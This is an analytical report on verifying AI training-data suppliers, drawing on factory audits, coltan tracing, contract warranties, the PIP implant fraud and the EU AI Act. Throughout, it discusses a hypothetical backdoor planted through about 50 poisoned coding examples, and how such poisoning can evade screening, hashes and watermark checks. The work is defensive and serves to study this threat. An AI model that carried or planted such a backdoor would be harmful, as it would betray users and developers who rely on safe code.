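The strongest positive case is the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which clothing brands and two global union federations signed in May 2013 in response to the Rana Plaza disaster. More than 200 brands eventually joined the five-year agreement, which covered about 1,600 factories. The Accord sent engineers, rather than general social auditors, to inspect each building's structure, wiring and fire safety, and it published their reports along with the repairs required.

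Brands had to act on the reports by helping to make the repairs affordable and by no longer buying from factories that refused to carry them out. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration. They did so twice, and in January 2018 one brand settled for $2.3 million, most of it to repair its suppliers' factories.

By October 2014, the Accord's engineers had found more than 80,000 safety problems in the first 1,106 factories they inspected. By the end of the first agreement in 2018, the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85 percent of the problems found in the initial inspections. Many factories were still behind schedule, and some of the hardest repairs, such as installing fire alarms and sprinklers, took the longest.

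The number of lives the Accord saved is difficult to calculate because factories were not assigned to it at random, and the government and another group of brands also ran inspections in Bangladesh during the same years. Still, the repairs are better evidence than a certificate, because engineers returned to check that a fire door had been fitted or a column strengthened. A successor to the Accord began work in Pakistan in 2023.

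### Applying these repairs to a data vendor

The payment reform would be the easiest to copy. Several developers that buy from the same vendor could contribute to a fund for audits, and an independent body could choose the auditor and set the fee. The vendor could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. The developers would also need to act on a bad report, even if that meant delaying a training run while they looked for another vendor.

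Surprise checks could work well for testing a vendor's security. An auditor could arrive without warning, ask for a list of everyone who can edit finished datasets, and check whether it includes freelancers who left months ago. If the vendor logs every change and its staff cannot alter the log, the auditor can also examine several months of activity, whereas a factory visit shows only a single day.

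Checking the auditor's conclusions about the data would be much harder. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney and compare its figure with the first, but no instrument measures whether a coding example is malicious. If one auditor mistook a planted Larkfield example for competent code, a second could make the same mistake, and their agreement would give the buyer false confidence.

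A buyer could instead test the vendor's screening by adding harmless, marked examples to the vendor's incoming work and counting how many the screening catches. This would expose a vendor that claims to screen its data but does nothing. It would not show how well the screening catches kinds of examples the buyer didn't think to include, which an attacker would have good reason to use.

Public reports on data vendors would need more caution than the factory reports in Bangladesh did, because revealing an unrepaired weakness in a vendor's systems could help someone break in. Reporting where a fire door is missing helps workers and does not make a fire more likely. The auditor could give the full report to all the vendor's customers and publish the findings once the vendor has fixed the problems. Customers would then learn more than they would from a certificate, but the vendor's freelancers,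 who might recognize an error in the report, would not see it until after the fixes.

Developers could also copy the Accord's requirement that buyers help make repairs affordable. A small vendor may not be able to hire a security specialist at its current prices, but a longer contract or a higher fee could make that possible. This would help against negligence and intruders, but not against a dishonest owner.

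The Accord's use of specialists is the most relevant reform, but also the hardest to reproduce. A developer could hire people who understand data poisoning to inspect the examples and test models trained on them. But these specialists can't show that a large dataset is free of planted examples in the way a structural engineer can calculate whether a column will support the floors above it.

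## Rwandan coltan: smuggled ore with valid tags

Coltan is the ore of tantalum, a metal used in capacitors for phones, laptops and cars. Miners dig much of it by hand in the Democratic Republic of Congo and neighboring Rwanda, and armed groups have long taxed or seized the Congolese mines. Around 2010, industry and governments set up a system to trace ore from the mine, so that buyers could avoid financing the war in eastern Congo.

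Ore tracing is a closer model for training data that passes through several companies than the audit at Ali Enterprises, because it follows the goods rather than assessing a building. But every later record depends on the first label being accurate, and several smugglers say that people in Rwanda attach genuine tags to Congolese ore.

### From the mine to the annual report

ITSCI is the best-known tracing program for tin, tantalum and tungsten ores. All of Rwanda's major coltan exporters belonged to it until early 2025. At an approved mine, a government agent weighs a bag of ore, closes it with a numbered tag, and enters the number, weight and mine in a log book. If a trader later combines several bags, an agent attaches new tags and records which old ones they replace. The exporter can then show a buyer a chain of numbers leading back to the mine.

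The ore usually passes through a trading company to a smelter, which extracts the tantalum. The tags are useless once the smelter has mixed the ore, so the industry concentrates its checks on smelters. The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body, has independent auditors examine how each smelter vets its sources, and lists the smelters that pass.

An electronics company is often many steps removed from the smelter. It typically sends its suppliers a standard questionnaire asking which smelters they use, then compares the answers with RMI's list. A US rule adopted in 2012 requires companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to report each year on their use of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. If they have reason to believe the minerals came from Congo or an adjoining country, they must investigate further, but the rule does not forbid them to use the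 minerals. An EU regulation, in effect since January 2021, places similar duties on importers, who have been able to rely on RMI's audits since 2025.

### What companies can find out

The latest figures on the US reports come from *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last in a series that Congress required from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports that companies filed in 2023. After an initial inquiry, an estimated 63 percent of companies could give at least a preliminary answer about where their minerals came from. Almost all then investigated further, and 62 percent of those said they could not determine whether the minerals came from Congo or its neighbors. Another 33 percent said the minerals might have come from there, and the rest gave no clear answer.

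The previous year's edition of GAO's *Conflict Minerals* estimated that 53 percent of companies could not determine the origin of their minerals. Both estimates have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so the apparent decline in knowledge may only reflect which reports GAO sampled. Either way, about a decade after the first reports, most companies that investigated could not determine where their minerals came from.

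Of the companies that sent questionnaires to their suppliers, 42 percent said that some had not replied. Other suppliers list every smelter they use for any customer, so a phone maker may receive the names of 50 smelters without learning which of them produced the tantalum in its phones. A developer that asks a data vendor for its sources could easily get a similar list, covering all the vendor's products rather than just the 100,000 coding examples the developer bought.

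Only 15 percent of the companies that investigated said they could tell whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of those that could tell said the minerals had not. Only seven of the 1,017 companies submitted an independent audit of their investigation, which the SEC's staff no longer demand in most cases. Companies still had to file in June 2026, but *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a notice from the law firm Skadden, explains that relief from enforcement still applies to some of the due diligence provisions.

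### Rubaya under M23

The mines around Rubaya, a town in eastern Congo, supply about 15 percent of the world's tantalum. By April 2024, M23, an armed group that Rwanda supports with troops and weapons, controlled them. UN experts estimated that M23 earned about $800,000 a month by taxing the coltan. They also estimated that more than 120 tonnes a month went to Rwanda illegally between May and October 2024, and called this the region's "largest contamination of mineral supply chains" in a decade.

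In a press release carried in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), Amnesty International reported that M23 fighters had forced people to dig, sometimes keeping them underground for more than a week. Amnesty interviewed 26 people and documented the killing of 18 miners at Rubaya and a gold mine farther south. Neither M23 nor the Rwandan government answered its request for comment.

ITSCI stopped tagging at Rubaya in December 2023, before M23 captured the mines, and later suspended its work in all areas under M23's control. Coltan mined there since then should not carry an ITSCI tag.

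### Tags in Kigali

The campaign group Global Witness spent a year investigating where the ore went. Its report, *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), draws on customs data and interviews with more than 70 people, including smugglers. Four traders said they sold coltan from Rubaya to Rwandan exporters in the ITSCI program and that this coltan received ITSCI tags. One said the exporter attached the tags in Kigali, the Rwandan capital, "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". Another said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities, who would bring as many tags as he needed. A third said he received his tags in a Congolese border town.

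If these accounts are true, the tags were genuine, and every later entry in the log books could be accurate. A buyer who traced the numbers back would reach a real Rwandan mine, but the ore didn't come from there.

Global Witness made a similar allegation in 2022, reporting that ore from unapproved Congolese mines, some of them occupied by armed groups, was leaving Congo with the tags of approved mines nearby. It also alleged that Rwandan exporters had used ITSCI to launder Congolese ore since the program began. ITSCI denied that its program had laundered large volumes. The 2026 account concerns a much larger flow, and the government responsible for the tags has a stake in it. Rwandan officials are supposed to attach the tags, Rwanda taxes coltan exports at 5 percent, and coltan is the country's second-largest export earner after gold. *Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026), a report on the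 M23 conflict, calls coltan Rwanda's "de facto reward".

ITSCI published a reply after Global Witness released its findings on June 10, 2026. It rejected the claim about unlimited tags, saying that Rwandan agents receive a supply every two weeks based on what each mine can plausibly produce. It said it had heard that tags from other programs might be available without limit. It also said that Global Witness had relied heavily on old allegations and had not linked any specific shipment to conflict financing. ITSCI added that it recorded 184 incidents involving implausible output or misused tags in 2025, 44 of them high-risk, and that in 2025 and 2026 it suspended four of the exporters Global Witness named.

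ITSCI also doubts the UN's estimate that 120 tonnes of coltan were smuggled each month. At that rate, about 960 tonnes would have crossed the border between May and December 2024, but the coltan that ITSCI tagged in Rwanda rose by only about 300 tonnes that year. Global Witness replies that smuggling was already high before M23 took the mines, so some of the tonnage would have replaced earlier smuggled ore. Some may also have left Rwanda without ITSCI tags. In 2024 other countries recorded more than 2,900 tonnes of coltan imports from Rwanda, while Rwanda reported exports of 2,384 tonnes. The small rise in tagged ore therefore doesn't refute the estimate, though it suggests that not all the smuggled ore added to the tagged total.

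M23's control of Rubaya is well established, and UN experts and Global Witness have documented large-scale smuggling to Rwanda. ITSCI's own incident reports confirm that people sometimes misuse tags. The evidence that particular exporters bought M23's coltan is weaker because it is mostly anonymous testimony from people in the trade. Several traders independently named the same exporters, and UN experts separately identified one of those exporters as a buyer. A Global Witness researcher posing as a trader from Rubaya also received offers from two exporters, including help with crossing the border. These offers show that the exporters were willing to buy, but not that they had done so before.

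Several companies dispute Global Witness's findings. Traxys, a large trading company in Luxembourg, confirmed that it had bought coltan from three of the exporters but said the ore came from specific Rwandan mines and had a different mineral composition from Congolese ore. It said it had stopped buying tantalum from Rwanda in May 2025. Halcyon, a trader in the United Arab Emirates, said Global Witness had no evidence about individual transactions. Most of the Rwandan exporters did not reply.

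Suspension was also easy to work around. Global Witness found that three suspended exporters had turned to another tracing program. It also reported that when one of the suspended exporters stopped shipping in April 2025, a new company with the same address began selling to three of that exporter's former customers. Neither company responded to the allegation. A data vendor that lost a customer over poisoned examples could likewise reopen under a new name. The ownership checks that Sherman recommends would help, since developers could easily compare addresses if they told one another which vendors they had dropped.

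### Why the smelter audits passed

Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of the coltan exported from Rwanda between 2023 and September 2025. All eight passed RMI's audits in 2024 and 2025. Global Witness believes at least four of them probably processed coltan linked to the war. Those four deny it, and three say their checks follow the OECD's guidance.

RMI's auditors review whether a smelter has a sound process for vetting its suppliers. Under RMI's standard, passing the audit does not show that a smelter's material is conflict-free, and ITSCI made the same point in its reply. RMI still rejected the claim that its audits can't ensure smelters are conflict-free. It argued that ore can sit in a warehouse for a year or more, so an audit may not yet have covered recent shipments, and that much of Global Witness's data predates the escalation of the war.

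Customers often treat a pass as stronger evidence than that. Samsung told Global Witness that it had reviewed its dealings with one of the Chinese smelters and had no concerns, citing the smelter's RMI audit. Ericsson also said the smelters conformed to RMI's standard, but promised to review the cases. Apple, by contrast, had told its suppliers as the fighting spread that their smelters must stop buying these minerals from Congo and Rwanda, because it feared that the industry's certification programs could no longer do the necessary checks.

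### Counting the ore

An inspector can test the paperwork by comparing what a mine could plausibly produce with what leaves under its name. Suppose a Rwandan mine has 100 miners with hand tools, who can dig at most 2 tonnes of coltan a month. If 6 tonnes leave in a month with the mine's tags, at least 4 tonnes came from somewhere else. The inspector can detect this without catching a smuggler, even if the log books have no errors.

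The check only works for someone who can see all the mine's sales. If the mine sells 1.5 tonnes to each of four exporters, every exporter sees an amount the mine could have produced. Global Witness says smelters and their auditors usually don't know who else buys from the same mine or how much. ITSCI is better placed because it issues tags for many exporters, but it can't see the ore that exporters trace through other programs. In 2025 it traced 2,038 tonnes of Rwandan coltan, while importing countries recorded 3,264 tonnes.

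ITSCI has found discrepancies this way, but the warning only helps if someone acts on it. When one exporter joined in 2024, ITSCI assessed that three of the exporter's four suppliers were delivering significantly more than their recorded production. ITSCI admitted the exporter anyway and suspended it in October 2025.

Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because neither Rwanda nor ITSCI publishes output by mine. ITSCI told Global Witness that the figures were confidential, and argues that the OECD's guidance protects such commercial information. National totals are less informative. Rwanda's coltan exports rose more than 2.5 times between 2021 and 2025, which Global Witness takes as a sign of smuggling. ITSCI replies that Rwanda has coltan mines and that investment in them has grown. UN experts have found that Rwanda's official production claims for the three ores conflict with geological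 studies, ITSCI's records and data from the country's own statistics office.

### The geochemical fingerprint

Another check tests the ore itself. German scientists developed an "analytical fingerprint" that identifies where ore came from by its geochemical composition. A laboratory compares a sample's composition with that of reference samples from known mines. Ores from different deposits differ because they formed under different conditions, and a smuggler can't change those differences by swapping a tag.

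Global Witness cites one unnamed expert involved in the matter as saying that Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply the fingerprint. It also reports that Rwanda has questioned the method's reliability. According to Global Witness, the method cost millions of dollars to develop and scientists broadly accept it as precise, but it has never been used for its intended purpose. It would still have limits, because smugglers often mix Congolese coltan with local ore, and a blend is harder to interpret than a sample from one mine.

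A cheaper test can also raise suspicion. Laboratories routinely measure a shipment's tantalum content before export. Global Witness saw a report on one sample that was more than 41 percent tantalum, while Rwandan coltan usually contains much less. The company that tested the sample said it could not comment.

The trader Halcyon and a Congolese exporter both cited fingerprinting tests when they denied buying ore from Rubaya in 2023. But unless an outsider can choose the samples and see the results, the buyer is still relying on the seller's paperwork.

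### Effects on armed groups and miners

Tracing seems to have changed who controls some mines. GAO cites a 2020 comparison of mining areas in eastern Congo. Households near traced mines reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers and more visits from state mining officials, but they did not report feeling safer.

GAO compared areas of eastern Congo before and after the US rule and found no sign that the rule had reduced violence. Violence had instead spread, particularly around small gold mines. Gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three minerals, which may have made those mines more attractive to armed groups. The SEC disagreed with some of GAO's findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that it says did not materially change the results. The study measured violence, so it cannot show how much money armed groups lost or gained.

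The chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump in June to end, revise or waive the rule. Their letter cites a study by the economists Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim, who found that the law increased looting of civilians and shifted militia battles toward unregulated gold areas. It also cites Washington Post reporting that the law pushed millions of miners and their relatives deeper into poverty as buyers withdrew. The letter argues for repeal, partly to encourage American investment, and omits GAO's evidence that the rule had improved companies' reporting, though GAO's analysis does support the letter's point about gold.

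The same concern divides those who want action on Rubaya. Global Witness recommends that companies stop buying Rwandan coltan unless they check its origin and grade directly before export. Amnesty wants all purchases of Rwandan coltan and gold to stop until Rwanda proves that it no longer receives smuggled ore. *Trafic de minerais dans l'Est*, on the Congolese site mediacongo.net, reports that Amnesty has since pressed the EU to suspend its own purchases. ITSCI objects that a general withdrawal would punish honest miners and contradict the OECD's preference for staying with suppliers.

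Strict vetting of data vendors could likewise push attackers toward poisoning web pages instead, and the paperwork could drive out small, honest vendors that can't afford it.

### Tracing data instead of ore

A developer can identify a file far more reliably than a smelter can identify a bag of ore. The number on a tag doesn't depend on what is in the bag, so someone can put a tag issued for a Rwandan mine on ore from Rubaya. A file's hash is computed from its data, so an altered file won't match the original hash.

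But a hash can only reveal changes made after it is computed. If an employee plants the Larkfield examples on Monday and the vendor computes the hash on Tuesday, the hash will match the poisoned dataset. The traders describe the same problem in Kigali, where ore is tagged after it has crossed the border. Signed attestations for software have the same limit.

The vendor could do better by recording a hash whenever a worker submits an example, much as ITSCI's rules call for a tag at the mine. The developer could then check whether anyone had altered the example between submission and delivery. This would expose the Monday employee if he had edited other people's work, but not a freelancer who wrote the planted examples himself. The record would also have to be outside the vendor's control, because a vendor that could rewrite its own log could pass off altered examples as originals, much as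 an exporter with spare tags can pass off smuggled ore as legitimate.

Counting is much less useful for data than for ore. A mine can produce only so much ore and can sell each tonne only once, but a vendor can sell any number of copies of a file, so there is no stock to compare with sales. A developer could still compare the size of a delivery with the vendor's workforce, which might reveal copied or machine-written data. If 20 programmers supposedly wrote 100,000 examples in a five-day week, each would have had to finish 1,000 a day, so the vendor almost certainly got most of them elsewhere. This check would not reveal poison, because an attacker might need only a few hundred examples among millions, whereas smugglers need tonnes of ore to make money.

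No known test can trace text to its source the way the German fingerprint traces ore. Geology determines the composition of coltan, but whoever writes a training example chooses every character in it. An attacker can copy the style of the vendor's other programmers, and a line of code is the same whether a student in Ohio or an intelligence officer typed it. Some text contains clues to its source, such as a distinctive phrase or a watermark from the model that generated it, but an attacker who knows that buyers look for these clues can remove or imitate them.

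A fingerprint would also be less useful for data than for ore. Coltan from Rubaya is objectionable because M23 taxes it, so a buyer who can prove where ore was mined knows whether it has this problem. A developer who proved that a training example came from a respected code repository would still not know whether an attacker had put it there.

In AI, the mixing starts before training, when the developer merges datasets from many sources and removes duplicates so that the model doesn't see the same passage thousands of times. If two vendors supplied the same example, the software may keep one copy and discard the record that the other vendor also supplied it. The software may also reformat the text, so the original hash no longer matches. After training, nobody can identify one vendor's contribution just by inspecting the model's weights.

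A developer can label each training example with its source and keep the label through merging and deduplication, which a smelter cannot do with the atoms from each mine. This takes few resources compared with training. If a vendor later reports a break-in, the developer can find every example from that vendor and every model trained on those examples. Without the labels, it would have to treat all its models as suspect or hope that none had been trained on the vendor's data.

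## A contract for clean data: what warranties can promise and recover

A developer that labels its training data by source can find everything a given vendor supplied. The contract between them largely determines whether the vendor must report a break-in, open its records or pay for the damage.

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant pays $1 million for 100,000 coding examples, and an attacker wrote 50 of them to plant the Larkfield backdoor. The table gives the main terms of an invented contract. The amounts and deadlines are illustrative, but most of the terms follow advice from two law firms. Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, from July 2026, addresses manufacturers that buy AI products, and Penningtons' *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* addresses British companies that buy from AI vendors.

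| Clause | Term in the invented contract |
|---|---|
| Warranty | To the supplier's knowledge, the data contains no malicious content |
| Sources | The vendor lists the people, companies and software that produced the examples, and updates the list |
| Audit | The developer may inspect the vendor's records once a year, on ten days' notice |
| Subcontractors | The vendor imposes the same duties on anyone it hires for the work |
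| Incidents | The vendor reports tampering or a break-in within 72 hours of discovering it |
| Evidence | The vendor keeps original submissions and editing logs for three years |
| Indemnity | The vendor covers the developer's losses from a breach, including claims by customers |
| Cap and deadline | The vendor pays at most $2 million in total, on claims made within two years of delivery |

### The vendor's promises

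It is hard to prove that the Larkfield examples are "malicious" because they contain working code with a security hole, and honest programmers write such code too. The developer could ask for a warranty that the examples contain no security holes, but no vendor could truthfully promise that about 100,000 of them. A vendor could more easily promise facts it can check, such as that only named workers wrote the examples and that a second person approved every later change. Those promises are easier to enforce, but the vendor would not have broken any of them if a named freelancer had written the planted examples himself.

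The words "to the supplier's knowledge" weaken the warranty further. If an intruder planted the examples and nobody at the vendor noticed, the warranty is true and the vendor owes nothing under it. If a freelancer planted them, the two sides could dispute whether the freelancer's knowledge counts as the vendor's. Without the qualifier, the vendor would be liable even if it had done nothing wrong, so it would probably refuse to give the warranty or charge more for it. As a compromise, the vendor could promise that it ran specified checks and found nothing.

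For the list of sources, Foley recommends an AI bill of materials that the vendor updates whenever it changes important datasets. The vendor should also promise that the list is materially accurate and complete. Foley notes that standards for these lists are still developing, so the contract has to spell out what they must include. For example, a list of worker IDs and the examples each person wrote would let the developer investigate one person's work. An entry such as "freelance programmers" would be too vague for that.

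Foley suggests audit rights for cases where inaccurate records contribute to a failure. Those rights would come too late for a dormant backdoor, which causes no visible failure until someone uses it. The invented contract therefore allows an inspection every year, even if nothing has gone wrong. Its ten days' notice gives the vendor time to prepare, as an announced audit does for a factory.

The subcontractor clause extends these duties to the vendor's freelancers and labeling firms. Freelancers are unlikely to have enough money to justify a lawsuit, but the clause can require them to prove their identity and keep their drafts.

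The 72-hour deadline starts only when the vendor discovers a problem, so a vendor that never checks its logs never has to report anything. The developer could also require reports of warning signs, such as unexplained edits. Early notice is valuable because the developer can set the data aside before training, whereas Penningtons warns that repairing the damage afterwards often means retraining the model.

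Foley writes that without good records, "causation becomes conjecture", and cautions that a vendor's own statements may not be strong enough evidence for a major lawsuit.

The indemnity covers the developer's own losses and any claim Larkfield brings against it, but the $2 million cap applies here too. A vendor earning $1 million from the sale has good reason to insist on a cap, since one uncapped claim could bankrupt it. The developer could ask to exempt fraud from the cap, which would help if the vendor's owner planted the examples and still had money.

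### Proving a breach

To recover anything, the developer has to discover the backdoor, trace it to this vendor's data and prove a breach, all within two years of delivery. The deadline alone could defeat the claim. Suppose the vendor delivers the data in March 2027, the developer releases the assistant that October, and a thief first uses the backdoor in May 2029. The claim would have expired in March 2029, much as the claims against KiK over the Ali Enterprises fire expired. The developer could ask for the two years to start when it discovers the problem, but the vendor would probably want a final cutoff, perhaps six years after delivery.

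Larkfield might notice the theft without suspecting the assistant. Its investigators would find a security hole in some code, but such holes often appear by accident. They would then have to work out that the assistant writes the unsafe code only for Larkfield. Tests of the finished model find some backdoors but miss others.

If the developer learns of the backdoor, it can search its labeled data for Larkfield's name and find the 50 examples. The vendor could reply that one of the developer's own employees added them after delivery, but a hash that both companies recorded at delivery would settle that. The vendor could also reply that the assistant learned the behavior from web pages. To answer that, the developer might have to train another copy without the vendor's examples and see whether the backdoor disappears.

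The developer would still have to show that the examples were malicious and, because of the qualifier, that the vendor knew. The original submissions and editing logs could help, for instance by showing that a manager changed all 50 examples the night before delivery. If they show that a freelancer submitted the examples in their final form, the developer may have found the culprit but still have no claim under the warranty.

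### The expected penalty

To illustrate how these obstacles combine, suppose the data is poisoned and the developer has a 25 percent chance of discovering the backdoor. If it does, it has a 50 percent chance of tracing the backdoor to the vendor, and then a 40 percent chance of proving a breach in time. The chance of doing all three is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 5 percent. If the contract caps liability at $2 million, the vendor's expected penalty is at most $100,000.

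Retraining a large model might cost the developer $100 million, in which case a successful claim capped at $2 million would recover only 2 percent of the loss. If the poisoned examples entered only during fine-tuning, the developer could go back to a copy of the model saved before that stage. If that repair cost $3 million, the cap would cover two-thirds of it.

Better evidence clauses raise the probabilities of tracing and proof. But even if they made both certain, the expected penalty would be only $500,000, because the developer would still miss the backdoor three times out of four.

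A higher cap helps only if the vendor can pay. Raising it to $100 million would nominally increase the expected penalty to $5 million, but if the vendor has $3 million in assets and no insurance, the expected penalty is only $150,000.

An honest vendor faces a much smaller expected penalty, because its data probably isn't poisoned. If an intruder has a 1 percent chance of planting examples in a given delivery, the vendor's expected penalty under the original contract is $1,000, which is too little to justify spending $200,000 on better security. A dishonest owner could accept $500,000 from a foreign client to plant the examples and still expect a profit. The damages clause would not deter him, though fear of prison or of losing every customer might.

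### What the warranty still buys

Warranties can still favor vendors that take security seriously. A vendor that already logs every edit can promise to do so at almost no extra cost, while a careless competitor would have to build a logging system first or risk making a false promise. If developers buy only from vendors that make this promise, the careful vendor gains business. The immediate loss of sales is probably a stronger reason for vendors to invest in security than the expected penalty for breaking the promise.

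A contract also gives the developer access to records it could not otherwise demand. If another customer reports poisoned examples from the same vendor, the developer can use the contract to ask who wrote them and what else those people supplied, even if it never claims any money.

Finally, the indemnity sets in advance who pays once both sides accept what happened. If the vendor itself reports that an intruder altered a delivery, the developer may not have to prove much. But the knowledge qualifier can still prevent recovery, because the vendor did not know about the intruder when it made the promise. The indemnity should cover any unauthorized change before delivery, whether or not the vendor knew about it.

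Penningtons thinks it is more realistic, as a legal strategy, to prevent an incident through contracts, due diligence and audits than to clean up after one. The arithmetic supports that view, at least for hidden backdoors.

### Doe v. Wal-Mart

Larkfield may have no right to enforce the data contract because it did not sign it. Employees of Wal-Mart's foreign suppliers faced a similar problem when they sued the retailer in California in 2005. Wal-Mart's supply contracts contained a code of conduct on pay, hours, forced labor and child labor. Under the code, Wal-Mart was to monitor compliance through measures such as on-site inspections.

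The workers alleged that Wal-Mart knew its suppliers often broke the code. They said that only 8 percent of its audits in 2004 were unannounced and that workers were often coached on what to tell auditors. They also said that Wal-Mart's low prices and short deadlines forced suppliers to violate the code.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumed these allegations were true for the appeal but still ruled against the workers. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.*, Judge Gould (2009) wrote for the court that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect its suppliers but had not accepted a duty to do so. The contract let Wal-Mart cancel orders if a supplier broke the code, but set no comparable penalty for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. The suppliers had made their promises about working conditions to Wal-Mart, so the workers could not enforce those promises against Wal-Mart. The court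 also rejected the workers' negligence claims, finding that Wal-Mart's inspections created no duty to protect them.

By the same reasoning, a developer could hold an audit right for years, never use it and owe Larkfield nothing under the data contract. The workers had no contract with Wal-Mart, but Larkfield buys the assistant from the developer and can ask it to promise, in their own contract, to audit its data vendors every year. Under the ruling, the developer can also enforce the vendor's promises itself, as Wal-Mart could have done with its suppliers.

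### The PIP breast implants

An audit right is less useful when the supplier sets out to deceive the auditor. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, began secretly filling breast implants with cheap, unapproved silicone gel in October 2002. It had appointed TÜV Rheinland to check its quality system for the certification that EU law required. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, TÜV carried out 13 inspections between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a violation.

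French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. By then it had sold nearly a million implants worldwide. An appeals court later sentenced its founder to four years in prison for aggravated fraud and for defrauding TÜV. With PIP in liquidation, patients sought compensation from TÜV, the certifier.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV in Germany for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. German judges asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the medical device rules required. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read the manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that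 a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps needed to do their job. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law.

France's highest civil court decided that TÜV had missed such evidence. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) recounts that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but had not added fake purchases of the approved gel. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department and should have noticed the gap. Employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed it.

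TÜV objected that comparing purchases with production was complex and that auditors do it only when they already have reason for suspicion. The court treated the missing purchases as that reason. It upheld the finding of fault but overturned the award of damages, because the lower court had blamed TÜV for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. The case then went to another appeals court, in Lyon. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two more French rulings from 2024 that allow the certifier to be held liable. German courts had rejected such claims before the Schmitt case reached the EU court, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

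The PIP case is a good reason to remove the ten days' notice from the hypothetical contract. Comparing PIP's purchases with its output would also have exposed the company, just as similar counts can expose smuggled ore. But 50 planted examples would barely show in a data vendor's accounts.

Larkfield would also find it harder to sue the vendor's auditor. The EU court held that certifiers check medical devices to protect the people who use them. A security auditor hired privately by a data vendor has no such role under those rules, and its contract may cap its liability.

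### Insurance and escrow

Insurance can pay when the supplier can't. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015) reports that the main people convicted in the PIP breast implant case could barely pay, but that a French appeals court forced the company's insurer to open a compensation scheme. A developer could require its data vendor to carry a policy of, say, $10 million and raise the liability cap to match. The insurer would then have its own reason to ask about the vendor's security before setting a price.

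The policy might not cover the attacks that matter most. Insurers commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder, which would rule out a claim if the vendor's owner planted the examples. Some cyber policies also exclude attacks by governments, which Banerjee and Aarne rank as the most likely attackers. An insurer would also usually want proof of what happened, so insurance helps when the vendor can't pay damages but doesn't remove the need for evidence.

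In escrow, a neutral party holds something for both sides and releases it under agreed conditions. Foley recommends escrow, or a review by an outside specialist, when a vendor cannot disclose details directly. The vendor could deposit its full list of sources and a copy of its editing logs, for release if the developer finds a suspicious example or the vendor closes down. The copy would survive a liquidation like PIP's, and the vendor could not alter it later.

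*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) similarly suggests that a trusted private company could verify sensitive information, such as where data came from, and keep it confidential. The developer would then learn whether the records supported the vendor's promises without seeing the vendor's list of freelancers. But whoever held the records would be checking what the vendor had deposited, and a dishonest vendor could falsify the logs before depositing them. Frequent automatic deposits would make that harder.

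The developer could also put $200,000 of the $1 million price in escrow for three years, and could recover that amount even if the vendor went bankrupt. The money would pay for an investigation but not for retraining a large model.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals directly with data poisoning, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applications. A general coding assistant probably doesn't qualify. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. It does not specify a test that the data must pass.

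The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This supports a demand for lists of sources and audit rights, but Article 25 does not require a warranty or an indemnity. It also doesn't mention datasets by name, though a purchased dataset is plausibly a component. Most components released publicly under a free and open-source license are exempt, so a developer usually could not use this rule to question the maker of a free dataset.

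Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) set the start date at December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, and at August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the applicable date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

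The duty to sign an agreement may not apply to the data vendor. Suppose a company turns the coding assistant into a tool that grades job applicants' programming tests. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and needs an agreement with the assistant's developer, but it has no contract with the developer's data vendor and may not know the vendor exists. Schnurr recommends that the legal duty apply only to suppliers with a direct contract, who would then obtain information from their own suppliers. This is practical, but the data vendor's obligations would then depend on what the developer negotiated when it bought the examples. Schnurr calls for more guidance on how far up the supply chain the duties should extend.

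The 2026 regulation also adds fines for "providers and operators" that breach the duty to make these agreements. It is unclear whether a data vendor counts as either, and a fine would not compensate the developer or Larkfield.

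## Mercor and Scale AI: vetting the companies that sell training data

A data vendor can keep its promises about freelancers and security only if it knows who works for it and who can get into its systems. Two of the best-known vendors have had trouble controlling access. Hackers broke into Mercor in March 2026, and a year earlier Scale AI had left project documents open to anyone with the link. Public accounts of these incidents describe theft, exposure and careless work, but not deliberate poisoning.

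### How the vendors work

A developer that wants a better coding assistant might pay a vendor for 100,000 programming requests with example answers. The vendor writes instructions and recruits programmers, who usually work from home as independent contractors. One contractor writes a request and an answer, and another reviews them. The vendor then delivers the accepted work to the developer. On other projects, contractors label images or pick the better of two answers from a model.

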